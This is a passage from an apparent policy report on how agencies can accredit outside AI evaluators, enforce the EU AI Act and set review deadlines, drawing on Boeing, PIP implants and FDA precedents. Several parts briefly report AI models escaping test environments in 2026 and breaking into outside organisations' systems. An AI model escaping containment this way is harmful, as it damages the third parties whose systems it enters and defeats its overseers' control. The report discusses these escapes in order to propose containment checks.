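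Pollution also fell, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely plants' emissions vary.) This modest improvement came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour where the regulator could act on them. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same researchers found that inspecting plants much more often did little to reduce pollution. Officials already knew how to find the worst offenders, and most of the extra inspections found violations too minor for them to punish.

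The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. A legislature that copied only the ban on result-dependent fees, as Illinois and California did, shouldn't expect the same results. Under the old system, plants didn't need to pay openly for a favourable result because they could choose an auditor likely to give them one.

The payment system would be easy to copy. If ten developers each owed $2 million for an annual audit, they could pay the state instead of an auditor, and the state could use the $20 million to pay auditors it assigns. Illinois can already divide its administrative costs among large developers, so a fee of this kind would be familiar.

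AI evaluations are harder to verify than measurements of smokestack emissions, which have an accepted physical test that a second technician can repeat. Two honest evaluators can disagree about an AI model because one found a better way to draw out its abilities. If an agency punished every disagreement, evaluators would learn to use the same methods and make the same mistakes. The agency should check whether evaluators ran the tests they reported, and investigate further when a different test gives a different result.

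Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Suppose six firms are qualified to test frontier models, and each already works for half of the developers. On average, only three would be free of conflicts for each review. If one of those lacked a biologist and another had no free staff, only one firm would be left, and the assignment would not be random.

### When Boeing employees acted for the regulator

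The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. This is an extreme form of embedding, because the evaluators work for the company whose product they approve. Under the system in place when Boeing developed the 737 MAX, Boeing selected and managed these employees itself.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. The US House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence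 that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA reported signs of undue pressure.

Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't fully understand the change. An AI regulator could similarly fail to understand changes that a developer makes to a model after the first evaluation. An evaluator inside the company may know that an update matters, but that knowledge helps the agency only if the evaluator has both a duty to report it and a safe way to do so.

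In response, Congress passed a law in December 2020 that requires the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it and prohibits company managers from interfering with their work. The law kept delegation because the FAA couldn't have replaced all of those engineers. AI agencies are in a similar position but start with fewer advantages. The FAA had detailed safety standards and decades of experience with aircraft, and it could ground the planes once it recognised the danger. An agency that delegates AI testing before building any expertise may not know which questions to ask.

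### How a licensed body missed fraudulent breast implants

In the EU, manufacturers of higher-risk medical devices must get a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private organisation that a national authority has approved. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The German company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants.

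In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland had visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing every visit in advance. It never had the implants tested or examined the business records, which might have shown what PIP was buying. The court held that the rules then in force did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, but did require them to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply.

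The PIP case shows that official approval is of limited use if the law lets the evaluator rely on what the manufacturer chooses to show it. It doesn't prove that notified bodies are usually careless, because PIP deliberately deceived its inspectors. The EU's later device rules require notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. An AI evaluator could similarly choose, without notice, which test logs to read or which model version to examine.

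Stricter rules also made notified bodies scarcer, because every one had to apply for approval again. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for certifying many existing devices until 2027 or 2028, partly because there weren't enough notified bodies. Such a delay is reasonable for a device that a hospital has used safely for years, but it is riskier for a new AI model, which has no such record.

### The case for regulatory markets

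Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, make the most ambitious proposal for private evaluation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would set required outcomes, such as a maximum rate of a certain harm. They would license private regulators to achieve those outcomes and require each AI developer to hire one. The private regulators would write detailed rules, test models and monitor their clients. A government could fine a private regulator or withdraw its licence if the regulator's clients didn't achieve the required outcomes.

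Hadfield and Clark argue that governments can't write technical rules quickly enough or hire enough people who understand them, while companies that regulate themselves aren't accountable to the public. A private regulator could pay market salaries, and competition would encourage it to invent cheaper and better ways to supervise models. It could also serve developers in several countries, which would save them from repeating similar tests. Clark has a stake in the proposal because his company would be a customer in this market, but the EU's slow hiring of engineers makes the argument about salaries convincing.

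The proposal depends on the government being able to measure outcomes. This is feasible for self-driving cars, because crashes are common enough to count, but much less feasible for rare disasters. Suppose a strict private regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lenient one's clients have a 3% chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record, and the lenient one has an 86% chance. The government would have to judge them on the quality of their work instead, which takes the technical expertise that the proposal was meant to make less necessary.

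Competition may also reward leniency. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $2 million a year and would normally remain a client for five more years. If an unfavourable report has a 50% chance of driving the developer away, issuing one costs the evaluator $5 million on average. With four such clients, the evaluator would lose $40 million if a false report cost it its licence. If the agency re-checks one report in five and detects a false one 60% of the time, the expected cost of lying is 0.2 × 0.6 × $40 million = $4.8 million, slightly less than the cost of reporting honestly.

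Re-checking three reports in ten would raise that cost to $7.2 million and make honesty the better choice. Assigning evaluators at random would work better, because an evaluator would no longer lose a client by writing an unfavourable report. But it would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark count on to produce better methods. As a compromise, evaluators could compete on the quality of their methods for a place on the agency's list, and the agency could then assign them to developers.

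The agency would still need its own engineers. In the earlier scheme for 40 models, the 20 full reviews took 240 of the 296 team-weeks. Suppose outside evaluators take over those 20, and the agency spends one team-week commissioning each review and another reading the report. It also repeats 4 of the 20 reviews in full, at 12 team-weeks each. Supervision would take 20 + 20 + 48 = 88 team-weeks, and the agency's total workload would fall from 296 to 144. Four teams could handle that at 75% utilisation, so the agency would need about 20 technical staff instead of 40.

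Halving the staff is a large saving for an office that struggles to recruit, even after it pays the evaluators. But the remaining 20 people would have to be good enough to find specialists' mistakes. If an agency cut further, it would have to drop most of the repeat reviews, and evaluators would soon notice.

### What accreditation should cover

Rules on independence address only some of the ways an outside evaluation can go wrong. In 2026, models under test got into real organisations' systems, in some cases during tests run by Irregular, the contractor that also tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. An evaluator can be skilled at measuring a model's abilities and have no wish to please the developer, but still fail to contain the model.

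Existing rules barely address this danger. Article 3 of the EU regulation requires the Commission to check an expert's information security, chiefly to protect confidential information. SB 813 requires California to consider "lapses in cybersecurity" when it writes its rules for suspending evaluators. That phrase could cover an escaped model but doesn't mention one. AB 1405 sets no requirements for containment. Illinois's Act requires reports of critical incidents, but most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a developer might not have to report a model that broke into three companies during a test without hurting anyone.

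Before it approves an evaluator for dangerous tests, an agency should check:

- that the test network has no route to outside systems, by trying to get out of it as well as by reading the design;
- that the evaluator and the developer have agreed in writing who configures the network, who watches it and who can stop a run at any hour;
- that the evaluator will tell the agency and any affected organisation about an escape within a day, without needing the developer's permission;
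- that it can protect model weights and dangerous test questions from theft;
- that it has insurance or enough money to compensate anyone its tests harm.

The written agreement is easy to neglect because each side may assume the other is monitoring it. The agency should repeat the network check whenever the evaluator makes a major change to its set-up, since one configuration error can compromise an otherwise secure design.

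An agency also has to be willing to suspend an evaluator that fails these checks, which is hard when there are few others. If three firms do most of the testing, suspending one removes about a third of the capacity. Suspension would be easier if the agency approved evaluators separately for each kind of test. A firm that let a model escape during a hacking test could then stop only those tests until it fixed its network, while its biologists kept asking models questions that require no internet access.

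## Deciding what to do about a reviewed model

After an evaluator reports on a model, officials still have to decide whether to close the case, get the developer to make changes, restrict the model or impose a fine. The EU has the widest range of options, since CAISI and AISI can't compel developers and the American state laws rely mainly on lawsuits.

### The EU's options and the condition for each

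The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out the corrective measures, and Article 101 sets out the fines. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the Commission adopted in July 2026, adds emergency measures and rules for closing a case.

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Close proceedings | The Commission has opened proceedings and finds no grounds for a fine |
| Make commitments binding | The model has systemic risk, and its developer offers during a structured dialogue to mitigate that risk |
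| Require compliance with Articles 53 and 54 | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Require mitigation | The measure is necessary and appropriate, and an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market | The case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the developer appears to have broken the Act |
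| Fine the developer | It intentionally or negligently broke the Act, failed to answer an information request properly, refused access or ignored a corrective measure |

The Act calls corrective measures "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine.

The compliance measures cover Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and representation in the EU, but not Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk. If a developer neglects those duties, the Commission can require better mitigation only after an evaluation under Article 92. Written answers aren't enough, and tests that a developer has voluntarily let ENISA or AISI run probably aren't either. If the AI Office couldn't carry out evaluations, it would therefore have to choose between persuading the developer, fining it and restricting sales of the model.

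The strictest measures, such as a recall, have the loosest condition, which is only that they be "necessary and appropriate". But in practice, EU law's general principle of proportionality would require the Commission to show that a milder measure wouldn't work.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares binding commitments to a procedure in EU competition law that lets companies settle a case without a finding that they broke the law. Both sides avoid a long dispute, but the Commission gives up a ruling that could guide other developers. The Commission should accept only commitments that an outsider could check. A promise to "strengthen safeguards" would be almost useless, but a developer could promise to run 400 trials on every new version and report any dangerous answer within two days.

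The Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitments, if the decision relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risk changes significantly. The regulation requires a closing decision only if the Commission has formally opened proceedings. If the Commission evaluates a model and finds nothing wrong without opening proceedings, neither the regulation nor Article 93 requires it to record its reasons. Many reviews may end this way, so the AI Office should record them anyway.

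Interim measures are the quickest way to stop a dangerous model, but the Commission needs evidence of an apparent breach as well as danger. The measures may also be open to challenge, because Articles 93 and 101 don't mention them and the regulation rests on powers to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. A developer could argue that those powers don't allow the Commission to give itself the power to impose interim measures.

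The European Commission's text of Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. Article 101 sets the same ceiling for every breach, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1% for refusing information or access.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. It has five years from the end of the breach to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. A fine doesn't make the model safer, so the Commission will often need to combine it with a corrective measure.

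### What an alert from the scientific panel requires

The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission "may" then use its powers to assess the matter, so it doesn't have to restrict the model or even test it.

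The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the AI Office to respond to any alert supported by a majority of the panel's members, or 31 of 60. The office then has two weeks to start an information request, an evaluation or a corrective measure, or to close the alert. It can delay the start of the two weeks by asking the panel for more information, and it can meet its obligation by sending the developer a letter.

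The office must give reasons if it refuses the panel's request to obtain information from a developer, but the regulation has no similar rule for closing an alert. Reasons are needed more when an alert is closed, because ignoring a warning from a majority of the panel is the more serious decision. The Commission could publish a short explanation for each closed alert, leaving out confidential details.

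The panel can also give advice without a formal alert. Virkkunen convened it on 9 October 2026 to discuss the summer's incidents. The AI Office followed the panel's advice when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

### Separating the facts from the acceptable risk

Engineers and subject experts are best placed to answer the factual question of what a model can do. Deciding how much risk the public should bear also requires a value judgement, which elected legislators should make where they can, and otherwise an authority that answers to them. The AI Act sets no numerical limit on risk, so the Commission, which the European Parliament can dismiss, has to make that judgement.

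In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's lower court, now called the General Court, held that scientists assess a risk but political institutions decide what level is unacceptable. The Council had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic in animal feed, because it might make bacteria resistant to medicines that people need. The EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk, but the court upheld the ban. It also held that an institution that rejects its experts' opinion must give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The Commission could therefore restrict an AI model despite a reassuring report, but it would need its own engineers to help write the decision.

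The two questions are hard to keep apart during testing. For example, evaluators have to define a "dangerous" answer. They might count 6 of 20 answers as dangerous if a vague outline qualifies, but only 2 if the answer must contain complete instructions. That choice depends partly on how cautious the agency wants to be, so the officials responsible for the decision should approve the definition before testing starts.

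### Four dangerous answers in 20 trials

In a hypothetical test, evaluators ask a model for help making a dangerous pathogen. It gives dangerous help in 4 of 20 trials without safeguards and in 0 of 20 with them.

The first result suggests a rate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%. The interval for the second result runs from 0 to about 17%. When there are no dangerous answers in n trials, the upper end is

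1 − 0.025^(1/n).

It would drop to 3.6% after 100 trials without a dangerous answer, and to 1% after about 370.

The results don't firmly establish that the safeguards work. Even if the safeguards had no effect, there would be a 5% chance that all four dangerous answers came from the trials without them. Real attackers can also keep trying. If the safeguards fail in 1% of attempts, 20 independent trials have an 82% chance of missing the problem, but someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting a dangerous answer.

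Two officials could accept all of this and still disagree. Suppose both estimate that leaving the model on sale during three more months of testing carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing €100 billion, an expected loss of €10 million. Withdrawing the model for those months would cost its developer and users €20 million.

One official compares the two figures and keeps the model on sale, subject to binding commitments. Her colleague thinks irreversible disasters deserve three times the weight of ordinary losses, so he counts the €10 million as €30 million and restricts the model. More testing might change their shared estimate, but it couldn't settle how much weight to give a disaster.

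| What to record | If the official accepts commitments | If the official restricts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The version tested, the definition of a dangerous answer, both results and their intervals | The same |
| Legal condition | How the developer's offer addresses the systemic risk | Why a restriction is necessary and appropriate |
| Acceptable risk | Why a failure rate that could be as high as 17% is tolerable for now | Why irreversible harm deserves extra weight |
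| Alternatives | Why a restriction would be excessive | Why commitments, or blocking only biology questions, wouldn't be enough |
| What would change the decision | One dangerous answer with the safeguards on | About 370 trials without one |

If anyone could download the model, users could remove the safeguards, so both officials would have to plan for the 6% to 44% range.

### How the EU courts would review the decision

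The Court of Justice of the European Union can review every Commission decision under the AI Act, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. It can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It can annul other decisions, such as an order to withdraw a model, but can't replace them with its own.

The Commission must give reasons with its decision, and the courts don't normally let it add missing reasons after a developer has sued. The decision must also be proportionate, which means that the measure suits its purpose, no milder measure would work equally well, and the burden doesn't outweigh the benefit. In the pathogen case, the Commission couldn't lawfully withdraw the whole model if blocking biology questions would protect the public just as well.

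EU judges check how the Commission made a complex technical assessment, but they don't redo it. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a German university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free. The Commission refused because it believed a European microscope could do the same job. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal because the Commission's expert group lacked the necessary scientific knowledge, the university had no chance to present its case, and the Commission gave inadequate reasons. An AI Office decision would be open to the same challenge if the office judged a pathogen test without a biologist.

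In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said judges should check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes all the relevant data and can support the conclusion. A court applying this test wouldn't decide whether a possible 17% failure rate is too high, but it might annul a restriction if the regulator had ignored the 20 trials with safeguards.

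Court review protects much better against excessive strictness than against excessive leniency. A developer has good reason to challenge a restriction, but it won't challenge the Commission's decision to close its case. Members of the public who wanted to challenge that decision would usually have to show that it concerned them directly and individually, which few could do. Officials who want to avoid lawsuits therefore have a reason to be lenient, so an agency needs internal checks on its decisions to close cases.

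### US courts after *Loper Bright*

CAISI makes no binding decisions for a court to review. If Congress gave a federal agency the power to restrict models, the courts could set aside decisions that were "arbitrary" or "capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act.

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983). The government had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it doubted that the belts would save many lives. The Supreme Court rejected the decision, partly because officials hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. An AI regulator that banned a model without considering a narrower restriction could lose in court for a similar reason. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v Natural Resources Defense Council*, decided the same year,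 the court said judges should defer most to an agency when it is making predictions at the frontiers of science.

Courts also used to defer to agencies on the meaning of the law. Under *Chevron* (1984), they accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

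Suppose a future statute let an agency restrict any model with "dangerous capabilities". The agency might rely on the test without safeguards, in which 4 of 20 answers were dangerous, while the developer might argue that only the product on sale counts, which gave no dangerous answers in 20. Before 2024, a court would probably have accepted the agency's interpretation of the statute if it was reasonable. Under *Loper Bright*, the court would decide which interpretation is better. It could still defer to the agency's factual finding that 4 of the 20 answers were dangerous, because *Loper Bright* concerns questions of law.

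Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring in the statute that evaluators measure capabilities without safeguards. It could also expressly let the agency choose the method. Under *Loper Bright*, statutes can give agencies discretion through words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", although the courts still decide where that discretion ends. State courts follow their own rules on deference, so the ruling doesn't directly govern their review of state AI agencies.

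### The cost of vague criteria

Vague words such as "serious" and "appropriate" let an agency deal with dangers that legislators didn't foresee, but officials have to justify their interpretation in every case. If the rule required the upper end of the confidence interval to stay below 1%, officials could justify a decision mostly with test logs and a calculation. To justify a "serious and substantiated concern", they also need evidence about the possible harm, a comparison with earlier cases and answers to the developer's objections.

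They should keep these records as they work, because the developer will examine them closely, and an engineer may struggle to explain months later why they discarded a failed trial. Under the implementing regulation, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can read nearly everything in the Commission's file except internal documents and a few sensitive ones.

Suppose 6 of the agency's 20 full reviews each year lead to a contested decision, and each decision takes two lawyers 12 weeks and one engineer 6 weeks. The agency would need three full-time lawyers and three-quarters of an engineer's year. The engineer would have to come from the same small teams that test models.

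### Structuring discretion without inviting evasion

The administrative law scholar Kenneth Culp Davis argued in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that agencies should structure their own discretion through open rules, findings, reasons and precedents. Published criteria are probably the most useful of these to AI developers, who can take them into account before releasing a model. They also constrain the agency. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the European Commission can't depart from its own published guidelines without giving good reasons.

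Precedents help officials treat similar models alike, but only if the agency publishes its decisions. They can also preserve mistakes. If the Commission's first decision wrongly accepted 20 trials as enough for a pathogen test, later developers would ask for the same treatment.

Requiring officials to give reasons for their decisions takes little work, but they may fall back on standard paragraphs. Peer review makes it harder to do so, especially if a second team has to argue for the opposite decision. If peer review took one team-week for each of the 20 full reviews, it would use about 5% of the illustrative agency's capacity. Peer review should cover decisions to close a case, which the courts will rarely examine.

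Critics of fixed criteria argue that developers will aim just below them. Companies do respond to legal limits this way. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found that unusually many French firms stopped growing just short of 50 employees, the size at which several labour regulations began to apply. A developer facing a 1% limit on dangerous answers could train its model on the known test questions until it gave dangerous answers to only 0.9% of them, without making its answers to other questions any safer.

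The objection is persuasive when the limit applies to a fixed test, but less so when it applies to the risk itself. If evaluators use new, secret questions each time, a developer that gets its failure rate down to 0.9% has done what the law requires. An agency should therefore publish the level of risk it will accept and how it calculates that risk, but keep the questions secret. It also needs the power to act against a model that meets the limit but is dangerous in an unexpected way. This power makes the rules somewhat vague again, so the agency should have to explain each use of it in writing.

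### No orders or fines by December 2026

By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a corrective measure, an interim measure or a fine against any developer of a general-purpose model. In October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported no finding of a breach and no penalty. In late November, Uuk still described only requests for information. According to ECO, Virkkunen told reporters that the first step is always such a request but that formal investigations could follow.

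If the Commission acts over the summer's incidents, it will probably have to defend its authority first. Hardwareluxx explains that the AI Act generally excludes testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico says the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Judges would be unlikely to defer to the Commission's technical expertise on this question of law, so a model already on sale would make a safer first case.

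Four months without a fine doesn't by itself show weak enforcement. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of the Digital Services Act's main duties taking effect, but fined no platform in the first year. It fined X in December 2025, two years after opening the case. The Commission has also not announced any evaluation under Article 92, which is more worrying because it must evaluate a model before it can require the developer to mitigate a systemic risk.

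## Setting review deadlines and what happens when they are missed

The Commission had announced no evaluation of a model by December 2026, but it hadn't missed a deadline, because EU law sets none for completing one. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay et al., 2012) defines a deadline as a target time combined with a penalty for missing it. For a flagged model, the most important consequence of a missed deadline is the default outcome, which is what legally happens to the model if the agency hasn't decided in time.

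### Four default outcomes

| Default | Effect on an undecided case | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Release allowed | The company can go ahead | US mergers; new chemicals in the US before 2016 |
| Release barred | The company has to wait | New drugs; new chemicals in the US since 2016 |
| Existing duties continue | Nothing changes until the agency acts | Models above the EU's compute threshold |
| Another body decides | The case moves elsewhere | Planning applications in England, which an applicant can take to a national inspectorate if the local council is late |

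Who gains from a slow review depends on what happens when the agency misses its deadline. If the model may then go on sale, a developer with something to hide has good reason to stall. If the model must stay off the market until the agency decides, the agency has little reason to hurry, because critics will blame it for a disaster involving a model it approved, whereas delay hurts the developer and its customers.

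Keeping existing duties in place after a missed deadline is a compromise, but it protects the public only as well as those duties do. Sending the case to another body helps only if that body can do the work. The EU's scientific panel, for example, could give an opinion on a late case but couldn't take over the testing.

### Deadlines in EU law

| Step | Time limit | Who has to meet it | If they miss it |
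|---|---|---|---|
| Notifying the Commission of a model above the threshold | Two weeks | Developer | Risk of a fine |
| Giving access for an evaluation | Set in each decision | Developer | Risk of a fine |
| Answering preliminary findings | At least 21 days | Developer | The Commission can ignore the answer |
| Acting on or closing an alert from a majority of the scientific panel | Two weeks | AI Office | No automatic effect on the model |
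| Imposing a fine | Five years, or up to ten with restarts | Commission | It can no longer fine the developer |
| Collecting a fine | Five years after the decision becomes final | Commission | It can no longer collect the money |
| Finishing an evaluation | None | | |
| Ruling on a claim that a flagged model is harmless | None | | |

A developer must also wait at least six months after the Commission designates its model before asking for a reassessment.

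The European Commission set the rules for counting time in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026. Periods start on the working day after the event, so if a developer learns on a Friday that its model will cross the threshold, its two weeks start on Monday. Documents sent electronically count as received on the day the Commission acknowledges them. A developer that files its defence on the last evening could therefore miss the deadline if the acknowledgement goes out the next morning.

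Before a deadline expires, developers can ask for more time, but only if the Commission set the deadline. The Commission must consider whether the request is well supported and whether an extension would harm the investigation. The Act sets the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission of a model, so the Commission can't extend it under this rule.

The five-year limit does little to speed up a case. If a breach ended in January 2027, the Commission could still impose a fine in January 2037, when the model would probably be long obsolete.

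### What applies while the Commission is silent

A developer that contests its model's classification most likely still has to meet the extra duties until the Commission answers. While the Commission tests a model for a dangerous ability, the developer can usually keep selling it unless the Commission orders interim measures. A model below the threshold stays free of the extra duties as long as the Commission hasn't decided whether to designate it.

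EU law has a general remedy for delay. The Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to handle people's affairs within a reasonable time. Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company can formally call on the Commission to act. If the Commission hasn't stated its position within two months, the company has another two months to sue. The court can declare that the Commission should have acted, but it can't make the decision for the Commission.

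This remedy might help a developer waiting for a ruling on its arguments. It would help much less with a late evaluation, because the Act lets the Commission decide whether to evaluate a model, and no one outside the Commission has a clear right to the result.

The EU could fairly easily set a deadline for the Commission to answer a developer's arguments against classification, perhaps eight weeks. If the Commission missed it, the classification would stay in force and the Commission would have to publish the reason for the delay. Developers would get an answer sooner, and a late answer would not release the developer of a dangerous model from its duties. A deadline for evaluations is harder to set because the time they need depends on the model and on the results of the first tests.

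### The 30 days in the American executive order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed several departments to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to certain models for "up to 30 days" before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The order doesn't require testing before public release.

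The 30 days are therefore a maximum, and a developer that gave access for three days would comply with the order. The period also ends when selected partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, and the order sets no interval between the two releases. The order covers models that the director of the National Security Agency identifies, through a classified process, as having advanced cyber capabilities, so a model can cross every compute threshold without being covered.

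The order has no default outcome because it leaves the government nothing to decide. It states that its section on releasing frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance". Thirty days is about a third of the illustrative 12-week review. That might be enough to run standard tests, but it leaves little time to build new ones or repeat a three-week run.

California and New York also give no agency a period to review a model before release. The reporting deadlines in their laws apply to developers.

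### How mergers, chemicals and drugs get through review

Three older American systems require a company to notify an agency and then wait.

| | Mergers | New chemicals | New drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 30 days for most deals | 90 days | 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs |
| Main extension | A demand for more documents | Up to 90 more days for good cause | Three months if the company adds major new material |
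| If the agency is late | The deal may close | Before 2016, the company could start production; now it has to wait | The company has to wait |

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. If neither agency responds within 30 days, the companies can complete the deal. An agency with doubts can send a "second request" for documents, which it does in roughly 2% or 3% of cases. The companies then have to supply the documents and usually wait another 30 days. After that, the agency needs a court order to stop them.

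This system clears thousands of harmless deals with little work, but it works badly when filings suddenly increase. During a surge in 2021, the FTC began warning companies by letter that its investigation would continue after the 30 days and that they would complete their deals at their own risk. The agency can sue later, but that is slow. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued in 2020 and lost at trial in 2025.

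Chemicals are the most useful comparison because Congress changed what happens when the regulator doesn't act. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before it began making a new chemical. If the EPA did nothing, the company could start production. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. The EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the 32,000 chemicals companies had submitted. Most of the other 28,500 may have been safe, but the EPA often had no test data to check this with.

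Since a 2016 reform, the EPA has had to reach a finding on every new chemical before production starts, so a chemical can no longer reach the market just because the agency didn't respond. If the EPA is late, it must still finish the review, and it must refund the company's fee unless the company caused the delay. GAO found in 2023 that the EPA had typically completed fewer than 10% of these reviews within 90 days between 2017 and 2022, and partly blamed poor workforce planning. The reform didn't give the EPA enough people to do the extra work on time.

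Congress changed the default for drugs much earlier, in 1962. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did nothing, although the agency could extend that period. Since the change, companies have had to wait for the FDA's approval. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 kept this rule but changed the agency's funding. Companies agreed to pay fees, and the FDA agreed to meet target dates for nine out of ten applications. The target for ordinary drugs was first 12 months and later 10. Since 2012 the 10 months for entirely new drugs have started after a 60-day check of the application, so the whole process takes about a year.

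### What deadlines and fees can do for an agency

A developer that knows it will have an answer within 20 weeks can choose a launch date, sign up customers and rent chips. Under an open-ended review it has to guess, and a start-up may run out of money while it waits. Deadlines also expose a shortage of staff. Because the EPA's reviews had deadlines, GAO could count the late ones and report the total to Congress, whereas an agency with no deadlines can describe a review that has taken a year as thorough.

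Fees can then pay for the missing staff. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The fees and the deadlines were introduced together, so these figures can't show which did more to shorten reviews. The deadlines probably wouldn't have worked as well without the money.

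Most developers could afford a similar fee for AI models. The 12-week review described earlier would cost about $440,000 ($310,000 for staff and $130,000 for computing). For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that is about 0.6% of the final training run's $70 million cost at 2024 rental prices. For a model just over the EU's threshold, it is about 6%, which would be a noticeable expense for a small company. Forty reviews a year at that fee would bring in $17.6 million.

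Legislatures need to choose the penalty for lateness carefully. The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets, which gave it a strong reason to be on time and perhaps a reason to rush. The EPA's refunds are milder, but they take money from an agency that is already behind, and Carpenter and colleagues note that cutting a slow agency's budget can make it slower. A legislature could avoid this by having the treasury pay the refunds, which would still embarrass the agency but wouldn't reduce its staff.

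Deadlines should also allow for the time models wait for a free team. In the earlier example, with eight teams and 24 arrivals a year, models waited two weeks on average. By the same queueing formula, about 18% would wait more than four weeks, and 10% would wait almost eight weeks or longer. If reviews take 12 weeks, an agency that wanted to start nine out of ten early enough to finish on time would therefore need a deadline of about 20 weeks, and longer if some reviews overran.

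### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The best-known evidence that deadlines cause mistakes comes from *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), in which Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They checked which drugs later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

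The FDA found errors in their data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said many were also missing from the FDA's records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later had one of these severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

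The corrected figures amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A simple test suggests that a gap this large between the two groups' rates would rarely arise by chance. But if four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 11% and 7%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Because the numbers are this small, the argument over individual warnings and dates mattered.

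In their 2012 study, which used more data, Carpenter and colleagues found that once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a drug still under review in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Late drugs no longer counted towards the FDA's targets, so reviewers had less reason to hurry them.

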